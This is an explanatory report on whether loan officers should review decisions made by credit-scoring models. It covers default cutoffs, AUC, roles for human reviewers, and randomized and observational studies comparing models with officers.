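# Human review of automated credit decisions when models outperform loan officers

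## How a lender decides, and where a person can intervene

Lenders earn money on borrowers who repay and lose it on borrowers who default, so a decision to lend is largely a forecast of repayment. For a long time, the employees who assess applications, called loan officers, made that forecast. Credit-scoring models now do much of this forecasting. They estimate an applicant's chance of default from the records of past borrowers, and the newer ones use machine learning to find patterns in those records instead of following rules that a person wrote. In most direct comparisons, these models predict default more accurately than loan officers do. Many lenders still involve a person in the decision, and some laws give applicants a right to this.

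Part of the answer is that forecasting is only one step in a lending decision, and a person can enter at several others.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a shop worker applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank first gathers data on her income and debts from the application form, her payment history from a credit bureau (a company that pools repayment records from many lenders), and perhaps the transactions in her current account. This is hard information, meaning it is recorded and quantified. An officer who talks to her may also pick up soft information, the impressions and context gained from contact with an applicant. The officer might learn that her earnings dipped last spring because she was caring for a parent, and that she has since returned to full-time hours.

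The model uses the hard information to estimate her default probability, the chance that she will fail to repay. The bank refuses applications whose probability is above a cutoff. Some banks also send applications in a doubtful band to a person, which is called referral. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light version in which risk analysts review each yellow case and make the final decision, while separate front-desk staff deal with the applicant. An override is an officer's decision that departs from the model's recommendation, turning a refusal into an approval or the reverse.

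If the bank approves the loan, it then sets the interest rate and the amount, usually charging riskier borrowers more or lending them less. If it refuses, it sends a notice, often with reasons. The applicant can then accept the refusal, send corrected information or complain.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and passed more than 5.9 million on to companies (CFPB, 2026). Most were not about credit refusals. They covered every kind of financial product, and the bureau says that credit-repair businesses and others misuse the complaint process. PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* finds that complaints are concentrated in credit reporting and scoring, and that incorrect data and mistaken identity are recurring problems. A person handling such a complaint may find fault with the credit file the model used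 rather than with its forecast.

### Where the cutoff comes from

The model estimates the probability of default, but the lender must set the cutoff for refusing a loan separately, because it depends on what the lender stands to gain and lose.

Call the default probability p, the gain on a loan that the borrower repays g, and the loss on a loan that defaults L. The lender gains g with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so the expected profit is:

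(1 − p) × g − p × L

Lending pays when this is above zero, which is the same as saying that g is greater than p × (g + L). Dividing both sides by g + L gives the cutoff:

p < g / (g + L)

On a loan of 100, a lender might earn 15 in interest and fees (g) if the borrower repays and lose 60 (L), after recovering what it can, if she defaults. The cutoff is then a default probability of 15/75, or 20%. The lender expects to earn 3.75 on an applicant with a 15% probability of default and to lose 3.75 on one with a 25% probability.

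A lender can make a bad approval, which is a loan to someone who defaults, or a wrongful refusal, which turns away someone who would have repaid. In this example, a bad approval costs 60 and a wrongful refusal costs 15 in forgone profit. One bad approval therefore cancels the profit from four good loans, which is why the cutoff is so far below 50%.

It also means that wrongful refusals are common even when the model works exactly as it should. If 100 applicants each have a default probability of 25%, the lender is right to refuse them all on these terms, yet 75 of them would have repaid. Nothing in the model's data separates the 75 from the other 25. To approve one of them, an officer needs further information that brings that applicant's chance of default below 20%. Approving the whole group out of sympathy would lose the lender money. Experience helps the lender little here, because it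 sees which approved borrowers default but never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid.

The formula leaves some room for judgment, which people exercise before the first application arrives. Raising the interest rate so that g becomes 20 moves the cutoff to 25%, but it also pushes p up because a more expensive loan is harder to repay. A lender that hopes to sell the customer a mortgage in ten years might reasonably use a larger g. A lender that cares about how wrongful refusals affect applicants, and not only about the lost profit of 15, would set the cutoff higher than profit alone justifies.

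### Ranking applicants

Studies that compare models with loan officers mostly report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model assigns default probabilities of 30% and 12% to two applicants who will default, and 4%, 8% and 18% to three who will repay. Matching each defaulter with each repayer makes six pairs. The model ranks the defaulter as riskier in every pair except the one with 12% and 18%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

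With a cutoff of 20%, the lender approves four of the five applicants, including one who defaults. If it lowers the cutoff to 10%, it refuses both defaulters but also the repayer at 18%. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that, for classifiers in general, catching more true cases typically brings more false alarms. Moving the cutoff exchanges one kind of error for the other, while a better ranking eases the trade-off.

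AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks applicants. If all five probabilities doubled, AUC would stay at 0.83, but a lender with a 20% cutoff would refuse three people instead of one. So a model can rank applicants well and still lead to poor decisions if its probabilities are consistently too high or too low. An officer would have a hard time noticing this from a single file, but someone comparing predicted with actual defaults over a year's loans could see it at once.

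### In, on and over the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" covers people with quite different roles. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three American law professors, use it for someone who takes part in an individual decision made together with an algorithm. In lending, that is the officer who decides referred applications or signs off on every application. A person on the loop monitors the automated decisions and steps in on exceptions, as a credit manager might by halting automatic approvals after a sudden run of odd applications. A person over the loop sets the objectives and audits the overall results. This group includes the committee that chooses the cutoff and the team that checks how the approved loans turned out.

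People in these positions have different evidence. The officer in the loop can phone the applicant. The auditor over the loop can't, but sees thousands of outcomes and could use them to detect a miscalibrated model.

Who counts as being in the loop also depends on how the loop is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator. If its task is to move the car up and down, no human operates it any more, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger does. Similarly, a bank that approves small loans automatically has nobody in the loop if the loop is only the final yes or no, but several people in it if the loop includes setting the cutoff. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count people who merely rubber-stamp the output as being in the loop, because the law often puts people in that position.

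Banks use the term just as loosely. The European Central Bank held workshops with 13 of the banks it supervises between May and August 2025, and its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) records that the banks interpreted "human in the loop" differently. For some, it meant only explaining the credit decision to a customer who asked. That explanation may be worthwhile, but the employee giving it cannot correct an error without the power to change the decision.

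### How much lending runs without a person

There is no good figure for the share of credit decisions that a machine makes alone. Regulators have mostly counted banks rather than decisions, and the share differs a great deal between consumer and business lending.

On consumer lending the ECB workshops are the most recent official evidence. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring, about two-thirds of all the large banks under ECB supervision that reported having such systems in production. The general pattern was that AI supported a human decision, except for small retail loans. Banks automated those "sometimes" according to the summary and "often" according to a later page of the same document, which gives an idea of how rough the evidence is. Nine answers on human involvement in credit scoring appear in the ECB's chart:

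| Human in the loop for credit scoring | Banks |
|---|---|
| Yes: AI supports the decision but does not decide | 4 |
| Yes: a person manually reviews AI decisions | 1 |
| No | 1 |
| Other | 3 |

The banks self-reported these results, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn in the accompanying article, *AI's impact on banking*, against generalizing from so small a sample. They add that banks aim for more human validation where the risk is higher. The figures also leave out lenders that automate with fixed rules instead of AI.

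Industry surveys differ on how much consumer lending is automated. PYMNTS's *The State of Digital Lending Readiness* (2024) reports that 70% of financial institutions had mostly automated their consumer lending, while about a third had done so for lending to small and medium-sized businesses. Banking Day's *Credit decisions trend towards AI* cites a survey of ten countries in which 24% of lenders had automated their credit risk decisions. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but wording probably explains more, since a bank can automate the forms, identity checks and payout and still have an officer decide. I trust the contrast between consumer and business lending in the first survey more than the level of automation reported in either survey.

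Few US banks approved business loans automatically in 2022, according to the FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024). One bank in ten had a scoring system that could partially or fully automate the underwriting of some loans other than credit cards. Fewer than one in thirty used such a system to approve loans automatically, and fewer than one in a hundred would do so for a loan of $250,000. Soft information, which banks learn through relationships with borrowers, helps explain this. Small banks draw on it more, while large banks lean on credit-bureau data, especially for smaller loans, according to regreport.info's *Half of banks using financial technology in lending to deal with compliance* (2024), an account of the same survey. The FDIC notes that as large banks take over more of the industry, firms that cannot supply the kind of information those banks rely on may lose access to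 credit.

Those answers are four years old, and practice has changed since. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes AI tools that score business borrowers and draft loan memos before the bankers meet, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. According to nocash.ro's *Allica Bank introduces fully-automated agentic AI loan decisions in minutes* (2026), the British business lender Allica began live tests in May 2026 of a system that reads an emailed loan request, asks for anything missing and returns a decision within minutes, with no person taking part. One bank's test is weak evidence about the market, and British financial firms in general still seem reluctant to give AI much autonomy. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms used AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) and 2%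 allowed them a high degree of autonomy, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). About 100 firms completed that survey, and it covers far more than lending.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that person to achieve. They list nine roles that person could play, which apply to credit decisions as follows.

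| Role | Purpose | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the system's decisions | An officer notices that the file contains someone else's debt |
| Resilience | Take over from a failing system, or stop it | A manager suspends automatic approvals |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision acceptable | An officer explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Respect the person whom the decision affects | An officer hears the applicant out |
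| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A named officer signs the decision |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | A reviewer ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the process down | An officer must approve each large loan before payout |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A bank keeps officers on for their own sake |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | A clerk enters data and passes on the result |

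The first five roles matter most to the argument about credit. In the corrective role, an officer can fix a plain mistake, adjust a sound general estimate to circumstances that the data miss, or counteract a bias that the model learned from past lending. Soft information matters mainly for the second of these. Friction has some value where a bank could otherwise make many bad loans before anyone noticed, and interface work helps applicants who struggle with forms, but neither requires an officer with better judgment than the model. The stand-in and "warm body" roles do not help the applicant or improve the loan book. Crootof and colleagues warn that people often present the defense of jobs as error correction, which makes it harder to consider improving the algorithm instead.

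Each role needs different powers. An officer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. An officer who justifies a decision needs to know how the model reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither, so there is good reason to be suspicious when a lender advertises human oversight without saying what the human may do.

A case from outside lending suggests how much a human reviewer can correct. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Review may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with. MIDAS was also so inaccurate that almost any attentive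 reviewer could have improved on it. When a credit model already predicts better than the loan officer, the officer has far fewer errors to correct and many more chances to overturn a correct decision.

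## How far models outperform loan officers

A lender can compare a model with its loan officers in two main ways. It can run the model on old applications and check the forecasts against whether borrowers repaid, or it can let the model decide some new applications while officers decide the others. The first way is cheaper, but a lender's records do not show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

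### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender's records include outcomes, the "labels" a model learns from, only for the cases that earlier decision-makers selected. This gap is called the selective labels problem, and it can make a model look better or worse than it is when tested on old records.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. When the officer talks to them, half give cause for concern, such as a business about to lose its main customer, and 40% of that half would default. Only 10% of the other half would. The officer refuses the first half and lends to the second, so the lender's records show a 10% default rate for files of this kind. A model trained on those records predicts 10%, and a test on the same records confirms it. But if the lender let the model decide alone, it would approve all 100 applicants, and 25 would default. With a gain of 15 on each good loan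 and a loss of 60 on each bad one, as in the earlier example, the lender would earn 375 with the officer deciding and lose 375 with the model deciding.

The test can also understate how well the model performs. If officers refuse reliable applicants for poor reasons, the results won't show that the model would have been right to approve them. Officers also reject the most obvious bad risks before the test begins. The remaining applicants are harder to tell apart, so the model's AUC drops even if it would rank the full pool well. The size and direction of the error depend on how good the officers' extra information was, which is much of what the lender wanted to learn.

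### A randomized experiment in car loans

Random assignment removes much of the problem. *Rise of the Machines* (2025), by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, analyzes an unusually large case. A big American car lender introduced an automated system in 2013 and kept its loan officers working alongside it. Each application had a 50% chance of going to the system and a 50% chance of going to a loan officer. According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, about 2 million applications were assigned this way and led to some 140,000 loans.

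The lender bought its loans through car dealers. A dealer sent the buyer's application to several lenders and picked one of their bids for the loan. Whoever handled the application at the lender therefore had to decide whether to approve it and at what price, and could still lose the loan to a rival.

According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the model was an equation whose weights came from a regression, a standard statistical method for relating default to a borrower's characteristics. The officers worked from guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, with an interest rate for each tier.

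The officers' loans earned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested. The model's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement, and carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. They also defaulted 6.8% less often, a difference of 1.6 percentage points, which implies a default rate of about 23.5% on the officers' loans.

About four in ten of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate their eventual profit. The model's advantage does not seem to depend on those estimates, since it was 2.8 points on loans that had already ended and 2.5 points on the smaller group whose full original term had passed.

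Applications were assigned at random, so both sides should have faced the same mix of applicants, and each side's results came from its own decisions rather than from an estimate of how it would have done. But *Human vs. Machine*, an early draft by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), explains that the researchers saw only the loans the lender ended up with after approval, pricing and a dealer's choice among bids. The experiment therefore shows that the automated process produced a better set of loans for the lender. It does not show how accurately either side would have predicted the same borrower's repayment, or how many applicants either side wrongly refused. The two sides made roughly equal numbers of loans, so the model's better results don't seem to come from lending to far fewer people.

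Sasha Indarte, a finance researcher at Wharton, raised a related concern in a 2021 discussion of *Rise of the Machines*. Indarte wanted to know more about how the firm had randomized. Data on refused applicants would have let the researchers check that the two groups were alike at the start.

### Conflicts of interest and complicated files

One of the two explanations Jansen and colleagues offer for the officers' weaker results is that the officers' interests differed from the lender's. Indarte reports that officers earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A cheap bid is more likely to win the contract, while the cost of a bad loan may take years to appear.

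A rule about loan size let the researchers look for this. To lend a risky borrower more than 125% of the car's value, an officer needed an exception and had to charge more. Officers who wanted to win a risky contract therefore had good reason to keep the loan just under the limit, and the officers' loans do cluster there. The borrowers on those loans had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies. Jansen and colleagues found that, just below the limit, the model's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the officers' loans, and the model's profit advantage grew from 2.7 points to 7.5.

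The other explanation is that people struggle to weigh many facts at once. To test it, the researchers defined a loan's complexity as the expected size of the error in forecasting its default. Suppose a forecast gives a default probability of p and is right on average. With probability p the borrower defaults and the forecast misses by 1 − p; with probability 1 − p she repays and it misses by p. The expected error is:

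p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This comes to 0.18 for a borrower with a 10% chance of default and 0.48 for one with a 40% chance. Complex loans are therefore mostly risky ones. When the researchers held the predicted chance of default constant, the model's advantage still grew with complexity.

In the published abstract, *Rise of the Machines* describes similar performance on low-risk, less complex loans, with the officers' results falling away on harder ones while the model's held fairly steady. A breakdown in the online appendix is less kind to the officers. It divides borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income, and gives the model's profit advantage in percentage points:

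| Debt relative to income | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The model outperforms loan officers by the most on the riskiest borrowers, as expected, but it also outperforms them on the safest. Whether officers match the model on simple loans depends on how "simple" is defined.

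Indarte doubted that the two explanations are separate, because complicated loans may also be easier to manipulate. One proposed test was to check whether officers bunched complex loans just under the 125% limit more than simple ones. Another was to check whether officers beat the model at maximizing their own pay. The answer matters to a lender deciding what to do with its officers, because better pay rules might fix a conflict of interest but won't help someone who cannot weigh fifty figures at once. Some of the shortfall may not be the officers' fault, since the lender wrote the tiers they had to use.

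### A simulation with small-business loans

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020), a dissertation that became a journal article in 2022, gets closer to the second explanation. It studies a Chinese small-business lender that assigned borrowers to officers at random. Liu had access to all the hard information that the officers saw between 2011 and 2015. Borrowers paid nearly the same interest rate, 24% to 25% a year, so an officer who approved a loan mainly had to decide its size.

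Liu trained a model on some of the past loans to predict repayment. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, which sort borrowers through a series of yes-or-no questions, with each new tree correcting the errors of earlier ones. Liu then simulated lending decisions on the loans held back from training. For each month, the simulation reassigned the loan sizes that officers had approved in order of predicted risk, with the largest loan going to the borrower predicted to be safest. No borrower received more than she had requested.

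Say the officers had lent 30,000, 90,000 and 60,000 yuan to three borrowers, and the model rated the first as the safest and the second as the riskiest. The first borrower would now get 90,000 and the second 30,000, while the third would still get 60,000. The lender would pay out 180,000 either way.

No borrower received one of these reshuffled loans, and people may repay differently when they owe more. Liu estimated that effect by comparing borrowers assigned by chance to generous officers with those assigned to strict ones. The result does not depend much on this estimate, because every yuan added to one loan is taken from another. If repayment changes in proportion to loan size, the effects cancel out across borrowers.

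The reshuffle raised the profit rate from 15.6% to 21.5%, a relative gain of 38%. A plain linear regression reached only 13.5%, worse than the officers, so beating them required a model that could find patterns a simple formula misses. At the car lender, by contrast, a regression equation was enough to beat the officers. One plausible reason is that the car lender's officers had a motive to underprice and had to work in coarse tiers, while the officers in Liu's study earned bonuses linked to the revenue from their loans.

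Liu also trained a separate model to imitate each officer, which showed what information the officers relied on. The officers used between 25 and 56 of the 205 coded variables, whereas 147 were useful to the repayment model. The officers also combined the variables in a mostly linear way. A simple weighted sum accounted for 83% to 92% of the variation in the imitation models' decisions, compared with 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. A weighted sum gives a borrower's education the same importance in every industry, even if education matters much more in some industries than in others.

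The officers also overreacted to figures that stood out. Liu counted a borrower as having a salient signal if at least one accounting figure was in the worst 5% of all borrowers. Such signals do help predict default, since 28.1% of defaulters had one, compared with 15.8% of repayers. But the officers gave these borrowers smaller loans than the model's ranking warranted. More experienced officers did no better and may have done slightly worse.

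Having more data does not explain the model's advantage either. When Liu retrained the model each month using only earlier loans, it was outperforming the officers by the sixth month. It still did better when it was trained only on one officer's past cases.

Other evidence suggests that limited attention affects these decisions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* that busy loan officers at a major Chinese bank were more likely to reject applicants of low social and economic status without a careful review.

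Liu describes the alarming figures as "red flags" that showed officers where to look for soft information, for example by phoning a borrower to ask about a jump in cash flow. The information they gathered this way helped to predict repayment.

The 38% gain comes from a simulation that avoids guessing about refused applicants by moving money only among applicants the officers had approved. But those applicants had already passed an officer's screening, which included phone calls. Liu's result is therefore strong evidence that the model ranked approved borrowers better, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the lender dismissed its officers and gave the model every application.

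### Profit, accuracy and the borrower

A model can outperform loan officers by forecasting default more accurately, earning the lender more or leaving borrowers better off. The car-loan experiment mainly measured the lender's profit. A lender can increase its profit without better forecasts by charging more to borrowers who will accept it, and part of the gain in that experiment came with higher interest rates. On a six-year loan of $10,000 at around 19%, an extra 0.44 percentage points costs the borrower about $2.50 a month, or $180 over the full term.

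But fewer of the model's borrowers defaulted, and a borrower who defaults can lose her car and damage her credit record. We can't tell whether borrowers as a group gained or lost without knowing what happened to the people whom the model and the loan officers each refused, and what the buyers who went to other lenders paid.

In some settings, borrowers do seem to share the gain. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformative Role of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Banking*, studied more than 4.5 million loans at a large Chinese state-owned bank that replaced human credit ratings with models in 2019. Small and medium-sized firms had been paying higher interest rates than large ones, and the difference narrowed substantially after the change. The smaller firms' default rate also fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 29.6%, relative to the trend among large firms. The bank did not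 randomize the change, and the pandemic struck partway through, so this is weaker evidence of the models' effects than the car-loan experiment.

Competition could also pass some of the profit on to borrowers. Indarte asked whether the car lender's gain would last once its rivals adopted similar models. If it wouldn't, part of the 10.2% gain comes from adopting the model before rivals did.

Indarte also questioned whether the result applies to other kinds of lending. Officers might do better where soft information matters more, as in small-business loans. Liu's study partly addresses this, but only for the size of loans already approved. Models might also do worse where more borrowers who could pay choose to default. Many people need their car to get to work, so they have a strong reason to keep paying even at a higher rate. The same rate increase on another kind of loan might cause more defaults.

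A better average does not mean a better decision on every loan. A model that earned 5 points more than officers on seven loans in ten and 2.6 points less on the other three would have about the same overall advantage as the car lender's model. The model did better in all nine groups when loans were divided by credit score and debt, but each group contains thousands of loans, and officers could still have been right about many of them. A lender would want to know whether it can recognize those loans in advance.

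### Where the gap stands in 2026

Liu's loans date from 2011 to 2015, and the car lender's experiment began in 2013 with a regression equation. Lenders have since acquired better models and much more data, while an officer can presumably weigh no more facts than before, so the gap between models and officers has probably widened for hard information.

The Chinese state-owned bank's first models, which used a simple form of regression, cut the share of small firms that the bank could not rate by 1.6 percentage points. In October 2020 the bank added data sources such as tax invoices and online transactions, along with more advanced models, and the reduction reached 3.6 points. Chen, Guo and colleagues attribute most of the extra improvement to the new data, but acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the data from that of the new models.

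Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read documents that a conventional credit model cannot use directly, but they are not necessarily good at forecasting default. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) gave a GPT model the details of loans from the online lender LendingClub and asked it to predict repayment as if it were the borrower. With this simple first prompt, its AUC was 0.505, barely better than guessing and well below that of conventional machine learning. This result is for one prompt and does not show the best that language models can do.

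Language models are more useful for checking files. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 188 mortgage tasks based on questions that loan staff had asked a working chatbot, such as which deposits count as large or whether the payroll entries match the stated employer. The best model scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit, and 83.6% after the researchers made it drop lower-confidence answers. When it had to list transactions, it almost never missed one that belonged but often included some that did not. The study did not test loan officers on the same tasks, so it cannot show whether they or the models perform better. The models it tested are also no longer the newest.

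Other researchers have used language models to add officers' knowledge to the forecast. In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT refine loan officers' written assessments, and adding the text to the usual data improved default prediction. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested language models as assistants for small-business lending, with three experts judging 70 sample decisions. However, an expert's approval of a decision does not show that the borrower will repay, and if officers misjudge borrowers in the ways Liu found, a model that agrees with them may repeat their mistakes.

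*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender that automated all its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. It then hired experienced loan officers to make the final decisions again, even though its model now uses more than 20,000 variables. A new interest-rate cap had made it harder to cover the risk of bad loans by charging more, and the lender wanted to reach small firms for which soft information would matter more. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes to the model's recommendations raised profit on average.

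## When overruling the model improves the decision

An officer who predicts default less accurately than the model can still improve its decisions by overruling only those it got wrong. If the model is wrong about one applicant in ten and the officer overrules it only on that one, any mistakes the officer would have made on the other nine don't affect the decisions.

### What an override has to achieve

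The lender from the earlier example, which gains 15 on a good loan and loses 60 on a bad one, can judge an officer's overrides by the same 20% default cutoff. If the officer approves a batch of applicants the model refused and 25% of them default, the lender loses an average of 3.75 per loan. If only 15% default, it gains an average of 3.75.

On these terms, an officer who overturns refusals has to be right more than four times in five. In the first case, only three in four of the people the model turned away repaid, though the officer could easily feel vindicated by that rate.

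An officer who refuses applicants whom the model would approve can be much less accurate and still improve the decision. A wrongful refusal costs the lender 15 and an avoided default saves it 60, so the officer only has to be right more than one time in five. However, the lender never learns whether such a refusal was right.

A loan officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the model could still improve on its decisions by overruling it. Suppose the model refuses 100 applicants, giving each a 25% chance of defaulting. Their files look alike, but a phone call would reveal that 40 of them have a 10% chance of defaulting and the other 60 have a 35% chance. An officer who calls everyone and approves the 40 safer applicants earns the lender 300. The officer doesn't need to match the model's skill with hard information, or even sort the applicants perfectly. If the officer approves 40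 applicants, the lender breaks even when 24 of them come from the safer group, compared with about 16 if the officer picked at random.

A profitable set of overrides can still include some that lose money. If the officer approves 30 of the safer applicants and 10 of the riskier ones, the lender earns about 113, but it would have earned 225 from the 30 safer applicants alone. Calls also reduce the gain. If each call costs 2, the lender earns 100 instead of 300, even when the officer sorts every applicant correctly.

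People with useful information do not always use it well. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025). Participants tended to take a fixed average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information that the algorithm lacked.

A loan officer who always splits the difference with the model would give a hunch as much weight as a fact. Suppose the model estimates a 24% chance of default for each of two applicants. The officer estimates 12% for both, because the first has a signed contract with a new customer and the officer has a good feeling about the second. Splitting the difference gives 18% for each, low enough in this example for both to get loans. A better officer would move most of the way to 12% for the first applicant and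 stay close to 24% for the second. In the experiments, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when their own information justified a change.

### An experiment with trade credit

Suppliers often let business customers pay after delivery, which amounts to a short loan with no explicit interest rate. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomized experiment with 428 suppliers that used an online platform to help decide how much of this trade credit to give. A neural network on the platform predicted whether each customer would pay late, and the platform turned that prediction into a credit score and a recommended credit line.

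Half of the suppliers received a slider set at the recommended amount, with instructions to adjust it to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation. This second group could still depart from it to some extent, so the experiment compares two levels of discretion rather than human decisions with automated ones.

The suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model's recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They raised some credit lines and cut others, and the average increase was much larger than the average cut, but they did not extend more credit in total.

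Customers of the lenders with extra discretion showed greater improvement in later payments and credit scores than customers of the other group. But the improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media. Economists have long assumed that small private firms in general benefit from relationship lending, in which a lender relies on what it learns from dealing with a borrower over time. Costello and colleagues take their result as a sign that models now include much of that information from other sources.

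The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports a similar pattern in a field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops. Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let staff adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and the adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average. Products with little sales history, which like the opaque firms provide less data for an algorithm to learn from, were among those that benefited most.

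When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risk but gained more future orders, so their choices may have been sensible. A supplier that expects more orders can justify a higher risk cutoff, just as a bank can if it hopes to sell a borrower a mortgage later. Costello and colleagues note that developers usually train a model on a single outcome, such as credit risk, while a person can also weigh sales. But they could not observe the suppliers' incentives, and the experiment was too short to show whether the orders were worth the risk. A supplier could also build the value of later orders into the cutoff instead of having people adjust individual credit lines, so competition is a weaker reason for overrides than information the model lacks.

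The experiment is good evidence that discretion can help, because the slider was assigned at random. It is weaker evidence about banks, because a supplier may see a customer's orders every month, while a loan officer may be meeting the applicant for the first time. Costello also sits on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.

### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence on loan officers in their study of the Chinese small-business lender that automated its decisions and later brought people back. There, a customer officer, whose job is to bring in applications, helps the applicant apply. The model then recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. One of 24 loan officers meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

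The study covers 18,490 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers also lent more than the model recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average instead of 127,000), charged less interest (14.5% a year instead of 18.2%) and gave borrowers about eight more months to repay.

The researchers valued these changes by comparing the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. In one of their examples, the model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much under half the limit and repaid it on the same schedule, so the model's terms would have earned 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference in profit divided by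 the amount lent, or 2.44%.

Chen and colleagues then looked for circumstances associated with larger or smaller contributions. The officers' written comments showed what soft information they had used. The table uses the 2026 version of the results and gives the differences in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
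| Comment explains a lawsuit or an odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Comment mentions the business's prospects | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind colleagues' usual pace of approvals | −0.70 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | −0.60 |
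| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for documents the model has already processed | −0.48 |
| Approval comes close to a public holiday | −0.39 |
| Approval comes at a peak hour | −0.23 |

Soft information is associated with better decisions, but conflicts of interest harm decisions more than any single piece of soft information improves them. When the researchers considered all the circumstances together, a hometown tie worsened decisions about three times as much as a comment about family support improved them. The company partly caused the pressure to keep up with colleagues by putting a large screen in the officers' meeting room that showed everyone's approvals in real time.

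The evidence on algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate, is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues measure it in two ways. The first is whether the borrower has loans elsewhere, on the grounds that the model handles such cases better than a person does. This has the largest effect in the table, but their December 2025 draft used the same fact to measure how complicated an application was, so an officer could do badly on these loans without being averse to algorithms. The second measure, whether the officer asks again for documents that the model has already processed, is closer to aversion. After accounting for the other circumstances, its effect shrinks to 0.20 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

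Fatigue seems to matter less, if peak hours and holidays are a fair measure of it. None of these circumstances would help a manager much in identifying individual bad overrides, because each one, even combined with the month, the industry and the officer's identity, explains between about 1% and 2.4% of the variation in the officers' contributions.

In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their recent loans. The hometown penalty fell from 1.57 points in the first half of the year to 0.31 in the second, and the benefit of family-support comments rose from 0.20 to 0.79. But the peak-hour penalty rose from almost zero to 0.60, and the penalty for being behind colleagues rose from 0.60 to 0.94. Perhaps officers who had to worry about defaults worked harder on each case and tired sooner. Other things may have changed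 in mid-2024, but the pattern suggests that better incentives can reduce favoritism without reducing fatigue.

### The same loans, two answers

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that the officers had done worse than the model on average. By April 2026 they reported that the officers had done better, although the loans and the officers' profit on them had not changed.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
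|---|---|---|
| Interest rate assumed for loans the model would have refused | The model's own recommended rate | Average rate on loans approved the month before |
| Average rate credited to the model | 18.15% | 16.39% |
| Model's estimated profit per loan | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Officers' actual profit per loan | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Officers' average contribution | −0.495% | +0.209% |
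| Loans on which officers did better | 52% | 57% |

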